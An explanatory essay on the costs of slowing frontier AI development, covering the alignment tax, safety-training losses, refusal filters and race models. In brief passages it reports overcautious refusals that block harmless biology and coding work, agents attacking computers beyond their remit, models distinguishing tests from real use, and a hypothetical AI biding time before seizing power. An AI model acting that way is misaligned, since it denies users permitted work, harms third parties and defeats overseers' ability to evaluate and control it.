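# Why AI developers find it hard to slow down, even when they mean well

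## What slowing down asks of a developer

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide many times a year how fast to go. A company can start training its next model now or in two months. It can sell a finished model at once or hold it for more testing, and it can assign its engineers to make models more capable or safer. Each time it chooses the slower option for safety, it gets weaker results, loses revenue or progresses later, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

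These choices matter most at the frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of their leaders say openly that the industry is going too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months later he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but committed Anthropic to 14 days. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), linked the difference to investors and competition with other developers.

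### From pre-training to release

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the largest stage, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product. In post-training, developers refine it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. They alternate between refining and testing the model until it meets their specifications,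 then build it into a product with web access and filters for harmful content, and release it.

Developers deploy models internally as well as releasing them to the public, and the leading companies have in-house models that are more capable than any they sell. Their researchers can use a new model to help build the next one. When AI models help build more capable models, which can then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

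Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A developer that delays a training run or a release therefore delays the return on that investment.

Developers and outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of programming problems. Benchmark scores are public and easy to rank, so the drop is visible when a safety measure lowers a model's score. The score often doesn't reflect the harm that the measure prevents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors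 such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

### Five ways to go slower

Slowing down can take many forms. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) included a general drop in the speed of research, a shift of effort away from riskier work, and a halt to some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. As Larsen and Dean (2026) point out in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, any measure that slows development must either cut an input (computing power, experiments, human or automated labour) or make the developer use its inputs less efficiently.

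A developer can delay a training run. This slows progress because every stage after pre-training also moves back, but progress may slip by less than the length of the delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November 2026. His median estimate was that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods.

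A developer that holds back a finished model loses the revenue from selling it, and a rival's model may top the rankings in the meantime. Anthropic accepted that kind of loss when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a developer whose own researchers keep using the withheld model may give up a lot of income without slowing capability progress much.

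Moving staff and computing power to safety work has nearly the opposite effect. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its computing power on research to make models more capable, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on other research, including safety. Under their reallocation, capability research falls to 19 percent, serving customers rises to 51 percent and other research rises to 11 percent. Progress slows, but revenue could even rise for a while because the company has more capacity to sell. They estimate very roughly that capping capability work at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay a runaway burst of self-improvement by a year, and say they are not very confident in any detail of the scheme.

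A developer can also accept a less capable but safer design. Many current models write out intermediate steps in words that people can read before they answer. A model that reasoned in internal numbers nobody can read (researchers call this "neuralese") might perform better on the same chips. Larsen and Dean name avoiding neuralese as a safeguard that makes development less efficient. The developer gets lower benchmark scores for as long as it keeps the safer design.

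Finally, a developer can impose a waiting period, a set time after training during which nobody may use the new model to build more capable ones. The developer can still sell the model, so revenue need not suffer, but progress slows because researchers have to keep using the older model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide ranges and come from his own group's model. If they are roughly right, a standing 14-day rule would slow progress more than a single six-week delay to pre-training, because the effect of a pause depends far more on which work stops than on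 the number of days announced.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call part of this loss the alignment tax. A system is aligned when it reliably tries to do what people want, and the tax is what a developer gives up by making a system safe in this way instead of building it without that care. Some people use the term only for lost capability, as Wiktionary's *alignment tax* does. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* also counts delay and expense, and this broader sense is more useful for a company's decisions. If a developer could release an assistant in June that scores 80 on a benchmark, or a safer one in September that scores 77, the tax is three points, three months and the cost of the extra work.

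The idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised it in his 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape*. Writing on the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara describe the smallest and largest the tax could be. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while at the maximum, alignment destroys all of a system's usefulness and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere in between.

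The EA Forum's *alignment tax* describes two responses that Christiano distinguished. One is to get developers to pay the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate so that they all pay. The other is to reduce the tax, by making existing methods easier to align or by advancing methods that are already easy to align. Reducing the tax is attractive because it depends less on developers' virtue. In a 2022 paper quoted by Wiktionary, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI said they wanted an alignment procedure without a tax because a tax encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

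Nobody can say how large the tax is for the most capable systems, though the word suggests a known amount. If researchers do not yet know how to make a system safe, a developer cannot pay extra for the safe version and can only wait while they look for a method. Waiting combines Christiano's two responses, because the developer pays now in the hope of a lower tax later. The delay achieves little unless somebody uses the time for safety research.

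### Who pays and who benefits

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Pollution is the usual example. A factory owner who fits a filter pays for all of it but breathes only a tiny share of the cleaner air. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes many potential harms from AI as externalities too. It adds that companies may underinvest in preventing harm when the consequences of an action take a long time to appear.

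A catastrophe can cost society far more than it costs the company that caused it, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A liability proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, starts from this problem and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. In a hypothetical example where only that estimate is real, a delay costs a developer $5 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster on that scale by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving to society is $16 billion, about three times the cost of the delay. But if the whole company is worth $500 billion, its own expected saving is at most $500 million, a tenth of the cost. A company that considered only its own finances would refuse to delay. Its staff and owners have a further reason for care, because the disaster would affect them too.

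Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Tsoy models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. A safer model saves the firms money, but the provider receives only part of that saving through the fee, so it may spend too little on safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. I expect the underspending to be worse for catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be customers and so would have no fee to bargain over.

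Safety research spills over in the same way, because rivals can use a published method without having funded the work. Delay also harms outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI might help to find, so slowing down is not automatically generous.

### Why the first very capable systems are the hardest case

A developer knows roughly what a delay will cost this quarter, but the harm it would prevent is open to dispute. Older industries have accident records to consult, while no such record exists for the first AI systems that could do harm on a very large scale. Testing does not fill the gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. Computer scientists also cannot give the kind of numerical assurance that engineers give in mature safety-critical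 industries.

Mild warnings are easy to dismiss. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic, and worries that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, though he says it has had similar, less severe incidents.

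Slowing down is also hard to time. Amodei thinks it made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, extra time becomes valuable only as models approach the dangerous level. But a lead also matters most then, because a developer can use its best model to build the next one. A close rival can also take the lead during a short delay. In 2022, Grace had already listed a similar idea among people's reasons for not slowing down, which was to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. That plan requires a developer to recognise the right moment and to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

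As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with each other, with Meta and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI does more of the work of building AI. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic went public that month, and within weeks its share price had dipped below its starting level. Many of the people doing the work are uneasy. In the summer, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

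### Pause and pacing

The letter's signatories deliberately chose the verb "pace" over "pause". To pause is to temporarily but completely stop a named activity, such as a training run or a release. To pace is to deliberately limit the rate of capability progress without stopping it. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to fit a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

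Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts pacing into input limits, such as moving computing power out of capability research; safety gates, which are standards a developer must meet before going further; and speed limits, such as waiting periods. A company can combine pauses with pacing, for example by stopping its releases while continuing its research at a slower rate.

People who agree that AI is moving too fast still disagree about whether to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would be better off with the option of slowing frontier development or stopping it for a while, Scientific American reported. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. Lifland wants to pause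 AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail, and then slowly.

Much of this depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Developers in the leading country might be able to make most of the sacrifice themselves if Amodei is right, but almost certainly not if Lifland is.

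Pacing is a smaller request, since the developer gives up only part of its progress, but it is harder to check. Outsiders can see whether a company has stopped releasing models, but not whether its research is running at half the speed it could. Leicht warns that limits on computing power in particular look fairly easy to game.

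## What safety measures cost in performance, revenue and time

Outsiders can measure one part of the alignment tax, weaker performance, by testing a model before and after safety training. Researchers have done this many times since 2025 and found losses ranging from zero to two thirds of a model's score. Lost revenue and time are harder to see from outside a company, and the figures for them are rougher.

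### Safety training and benchmark scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older technique, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models reduced the damage, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

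Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can lose much more performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Before this training, it averaged 63.4 percent on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, and it gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a separate set of harmful questions. Training on short, flat refusals cut the harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the average score to 32.5 percent. The underlying model had scored 40.8 percent before it was trained to reason, so the safety training erased more than the entire gain from reasoning training. Training on refusals with long written reasoning reduced the average score less, to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the separate set.

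The loss in performance varied between models. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA after training on the reasoned refusals, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues noted that a DeepSeek model had written the refusals, and suspected that a model loses less performance when trained on text that resembles its own.

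Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They kept the original wherever a rewrite rambled or drifted into commentary. Training on the original short refusals cut the smaller s1.1-7B's score on four tests from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7 percent, though the model's safety score was 96.3 instead of 99.5. With another set of safety examples, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points.

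Another remedy is to change less of the model during safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's existing numbers and trains a small addition to them. Ordinary safety training changes a model in many directions at once, but refusing harmful requests seems to require changes in very few. LoRA made three reasoning models about as safe as full retraining did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with some scores slightly lower and others higher. It failed on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, which fitted the researchers' theory that LoRA works when the ability to preserve is complex and the new behaviour is simple. However, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports minimal losses from LoRA on instruction-following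 models too, so it is unclear whether this limit holds.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went after the conflict itself. At each step of training they calculate one adjustment that would make the model safer (call it *s*) and another that would make it reason better (*r*). If the two pull against each other, meaning that their inner product *s·r* is negative, they replace *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*

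This removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because small errors can build up over many steps, but test scores changed little. On tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 73.35 to 73.84 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.50 to 64.82. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.63 to 85.29 on a general knowledge test.

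Developers can also add safety measures during pre-training. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included about 1 percent synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. In thousands of scenarios offering two actions, the resulting model chose the bad one 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without the documents. After post-training, the average score on seven benchmarks was two to four points lower with the documents than without them. They trained each model only once, so part of that gap could be chance. Adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has.

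These results suggest that much of the early "safety tax" came from crude methods, and that a developer with good engineers could avoid most of it. But nearly all the models tested are small, and even DeepSeek-R1 is far behind today's best. The tests cover refusals of harmful questions and choices in short scenarios, so they provide little evidence about what a developer would give up to make a highly capable agent trustworthy over days of unsupervised work.

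### Costs that benchmark scores miss

Safety training can make a model less useful without lowering its test scores. Sun and colleagues tested one model on harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious. It wrongly refused 4.67 percent of them before safety training and 22.33 percent afterwards, even though they had trained it specifically to avoid this mistake. Without that extra training, it refused 47.67 percent. The mathematics scores don't reflect this problem because algebra problems don't look like dangerous requests.

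Some of the lost helpfulness doesn't come from refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer to harmless but sensitive-sounding questions. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained only a small part of the altered copies' advantage. When both versions answered, the original model's answers tended to be less complete and harder to act on. Speakers of most other languages lost more helpfulness than English speakers did, and often got weaker protection as well.

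The best public evidence of how safety measures affect a frontier model concerns filters rather than training. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for dangerous content. The classifiers screened questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and building AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

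*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 twice. On GPQA, Fable 5 came second with 93.18 percent when a weaker model answered the questions it refused, but 94th with 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. The filters sharply reduced scores in a few subjects and had little effect elsewhere, so the measured loss in performance depends heavily on which benchmark a buyer looks at.

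Tightening a safety filter can also lower a model's measured performance. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July after an interruption, Anthropic had added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which also caught harmless coding requests. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, found that Fable 5 scored 54.8 percent on software engineering, about 10 points below its June result. Its scores on professional services tasks hardly changed. Fable 5 still ranked first in software engineering, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8, but in a closer contest a drop of that size would have lowered its rank.

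The next release had the same problem. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 85.02 percent on a test of command-line work, or 79.03 percent if tasks that needed a fallback counted as failures.

### Refused requests and withheld products

Each wrongly refused request is a small failure of a product that somebody has paid for. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These fallbacks were not spread evenly across subjects. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, and a writer for Understanding AI triggered the weaker model by asking "What is protein?"

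The product was close to useless for some customers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. LatchBio, which sells software to biologists, found that Fable 5.1 often stopped partway through an analysis. By then it had typically written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments), so the user had already waited for work that was left unfinished.

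Safeguards can also reduce goodwill toward a developer. Anthropic initially hid from users the Fable 5 safeguards on frontier language model development. After complaints, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined its filters. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

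This evidence is not enough to estimate lost revenue, and Anthropic has not given a figure. Some of the frustrated customers probably stayed with the company. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 addressed many complaints about Fable 5's refusals and scored 70 percent on a coding test, compared with 70.5 percent for Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. Anthropic would have lost some income from a customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5, but far less than from one who left for OpenAI.

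Computing costs are easier to identify, though not necessarily to add up. The refusal training by Huang and colleagues took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, a negligible expense for a large company. At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues used 1,024 chips for their largest model. Classifiers are a running cost. Anthropic runs them on every request to Fable 5 and its successors, so the company pays to check mostly harmless requests in order to catch the few dangerous ones.

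Anthropic also lost 19 days of sales of Fable 5, its best public model, just after launch because of US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls, applied on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using the model, and that the company suspended it for everyone until 1 July because it could not check nationality in real time. The later Mercor ranking suggests that the absence did little lasting harm to Anthropic's technical position, but the ranking doesn't show how many customers signed contracts elsewhere in the meantime.

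Anthropic says it released Fable 5 with a broad biology filter because waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". The company has an interest in presenting its decision as a sensible middle course. Still, the reasoning is easy to follow, since a delay shuts out every customer while a crude filter annoys only one group of them.

### What a six-week delay costs

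A delay also reduces what a model is worth when it goes on sale, because AI gets cheaper so fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

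Suppose a developer holds back a finished model for six weeks. If the cost of achieving a given score falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.34 (13^(6/52)) in that time. When the developer releases the model, rivals can therefore offer the same score at about 74 percent of the original cost.

For a frontier developer, this average probably understates how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, by 66 percent a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. At that rate, rivals could match the score six weeks later at 61 percent of the original cost. Roodman and Bye tentatively suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a delay would use up the most profitable weeks in the model's life.

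Other measures show much smaller price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index of AI providers' posted prices, adjusted for model quality. It fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because newer reasoning models use more tokens, which cancelled the drop in price per token. Customers who pay for finished work may therefore save less than the benchmark figures imply.

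The table shows what it would cost to match the held-back model at the end of the delay, as a share of the cost at the start, for each rate and length of delay.

| Length of delay | 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, average) | 75-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores) | Twofold a year (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 91% | 85% | 97% |
| Six weeks | 74% | 61% | 92% |
| 90 days | 53% | 34% | 84% |

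Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and an improved biology classifier 59 days later, on 7 August. If it had delayed the model until the improved classifier was ready, rivals could by then have matched the model for about 66 percent of the original cost if costs fell at the average rate, or about half if they fell at the faster rate.

These calculations overstate the loss in some ways. A developer's own work also brings costs down. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA at 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent. A developer that holds back a model can spend the delay making it cheaper to run, and so launch at a lower cost. If no rival can yet reach the score at any price, a six-week delay may lose the developer six weeks of sales but not its advantage. The calculations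 apply best where several companies are about level, which is also where each has most reason to fear a delay. How large a loss a company can bear depends partly on its cash and its investors.

### The reasonable developer in a hurry

A developer may care about safety as much as its critics do and still be unable to take every precaution. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* analyses this case, which it calls the rushed reasonable developer. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users. In the paper's example, a competitor is a year behind, and the developer believes that letting it catch up would be disastrous.

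Such a developer has a safety budget, the amount of usefulness it will give up to reduce risk. Usefulness can be measured as speed, so a precaution might be as much of a loss as slowing all of the company's work by 20 percent. The developer adopts the precautions that remove the most risk for each unit of speed lost, and stops when the next one would lose more than it is worth. In these terms, Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax are to enlarge the budget or to get more safety from it. LoRA does the second, since it gives about the same number of refusals with much less loss of reasoning ability.

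In this model, making the developer more capable can lead it to sacrifice more for safety. This follows if each further unit of capability is worth less to the developer than the one before. For example, if the value of progress were the square root of its speed, a developer moving at speed 100 that gave up 10 units of speed would lose about 0.5 units of value, because the square root would fall from 10 to about 9.5. A developer moving at speed 25 would lose about 1.1 units from the same sacrifice. The faster developer loses less than half as much value from the same precaution, so it will accept some precautions that the slower one refuses.

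This depends on the kind of precaution. A team of safety testers costs about the same however fast the company is moving, so the argument works well there. A rule that slows everything by 20 percent takes 20 units from the fast developer and only 5 from the slow one. In the same made-up case, the fast developer loses about twice as much value (1.1 against 0.5), so the slow developer has the advantage. The fast developer would regain it only if the value of extra speed tailed off much more steeply. Waiting periods and limits on computing power are closer to the 20 percent rule than to the team of testers, so a capable developer won't necessarily find it easier to slow down.

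Redwood Research also thinks that the effect is weaker than one would expect, because advances leak to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. A developer that pushes ahead to make room for caution therefore speeds up its rivals too. The model also assumes that the developer chooses precautions based on how much risk they remove. A company that acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff may choose quite different ones.

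### Safety work that pays for itself

Some precautions also benefit the company that takes them. Some people in the field use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances within 3 to 12 months. If there are enough of these, much of the problem goes away, because companies will do the work out of self-interest.

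RLHF is the standard example of a safety measure that also makes a product easier to sell. Jan Leike, who worked on it at OpenAI, estimated that it made up 5 to 20 percent of the cost of an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The resulting model did what people asked and was less likely to embarrass the company, which made it much easier to sell. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, cites its own product as another example. The product breaks a literature review into small steps that people can check. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they are paying for the same checking that makes the system more trustworthy. Elicit has an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

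Customers have a reason to pay for safety when they would suffer from the failure themselves. They want accurate answers and agents that don't delete the wrong files. But when Fable 5 refuses a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist gets no benefit, because the refusal protects strangers from biological weapons. Customers also see no benefit from precautions against an AI system that would behave well until it had a chance to seize power, since the system would satisfy them until then.

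Experiments on safety training also show few large gains in performance. A 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point, which is too little to help sell it, and the better methods mostly keep the loss in performance close to zero.

Windfalls, the safety measures that also make a product more attractive, help least with slowing down, because they bring in users and money that pay for the next, more capable model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brought in both on a very large scale. Companies are good at finding profitable ideas, so they tend to adopt a windfall soon after someone discovers it. Outside researchers can speed this up by finding and publishing more windfalls, especially where companies keep their methods secret. By contrast, a developer that holds back a finished model for six weeks has nothing extra to sell during those weeks, and it can recover the lost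 money only if the delay prevents a failure that would have cost more.

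## How competition punishes caution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a model risks losing customers to less careful rivals. Companies also react quickly when they fall behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on key benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" and moved resources away from planned products.

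Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain how competition can push developers to go faster than any of them would like, and when they could all slow down.

### Two developers, two speeds

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In this table, the first number in each pair is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

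| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Either way, A does better by racing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer certain that its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

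The July 2026 Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used "prisoner's dilemma" to describe the position of the American AI companies. An open letter on pacing by employees of those companies had said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

The dilemma depends on racing alone being worth 4, though. A developer might fear that rushing its own model could cause a disaster that hurts it along with everyone else. Suppose this fear lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2. (An enforceable penalty for racing could do the same.) A now does better by slowing down if B slows down, since 3 is more than 2, but still does better by racing if B races. Both slowing down and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the developers trust each other to slow down.

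Suppose slowing down is worth 3 to developer A if developer B also slows down and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 2 if B slows down and 1 if B races. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above one half. Two developers that would both rather slow down together will still race if each thinks the other will probably race.

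*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this game a trust dilemma, and argues that it fits a race between states to build superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does, because superintelligence is so dangerous. Some company leaders talk as if they are in a trust dilemma too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. He said "I think so", and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same, since it too prefers payoffs of 3 each to 1 each. The games differ in what a developer would do once its rivals had stopped, and Hassabis and Amodei have never been in that position.

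### How much safety a leader can afford

Real developers can choose among many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

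Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for three levels of information: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

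The result is easiest to derive when everyone's capability is public. Suppose the leader has a capability lead of *D* over the second team and chooses safety level *s*. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains by cutting corners if

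*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have while still winning. This is *s* = *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead and *e* is enmity, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. The paper reaches the same result. With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 0.8 if enmity is 1, 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, and 0 if enmity is 0.2 or less.

In the middle case, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the second team has no reason to cut further.

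All of these teams want to avoid disaster, and a team with an enmity of 0.5 still thinks a rival's safe success is half as good as its own. Well-meaning people could easily feel that way, especially if they believed their rivals would use AI badly. Yet the probability of disaster is 60 percent. For the race to be safe, the teams must not only want AI to go well but also be fairly content for someone else to win.

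Goodwill on the leader's side alone does not help either. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its arithmetic also works for teams that differ. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and no enmity, while the second team's enmity is 0.5. Whatever safety level the second team picks, the leader can win with a level 0.2 higher, so winning always looks safer to the leader than losing. The leader keeps lowering its safety to stay in front and ends up at 0.4, as before. If it had instead committed to total safety and accepted defeat, the second team would have won with a safety level just under 0.8, and the probability of disaster would have been about 20 percent instead of 60. The leader tripled the risk through a series of cuts that were each a reasonable response to its rival.

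### More teams and more information

The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

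Adding teams raises the risk in every row. With more teams, the best one is usually closer to the second best. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. But extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

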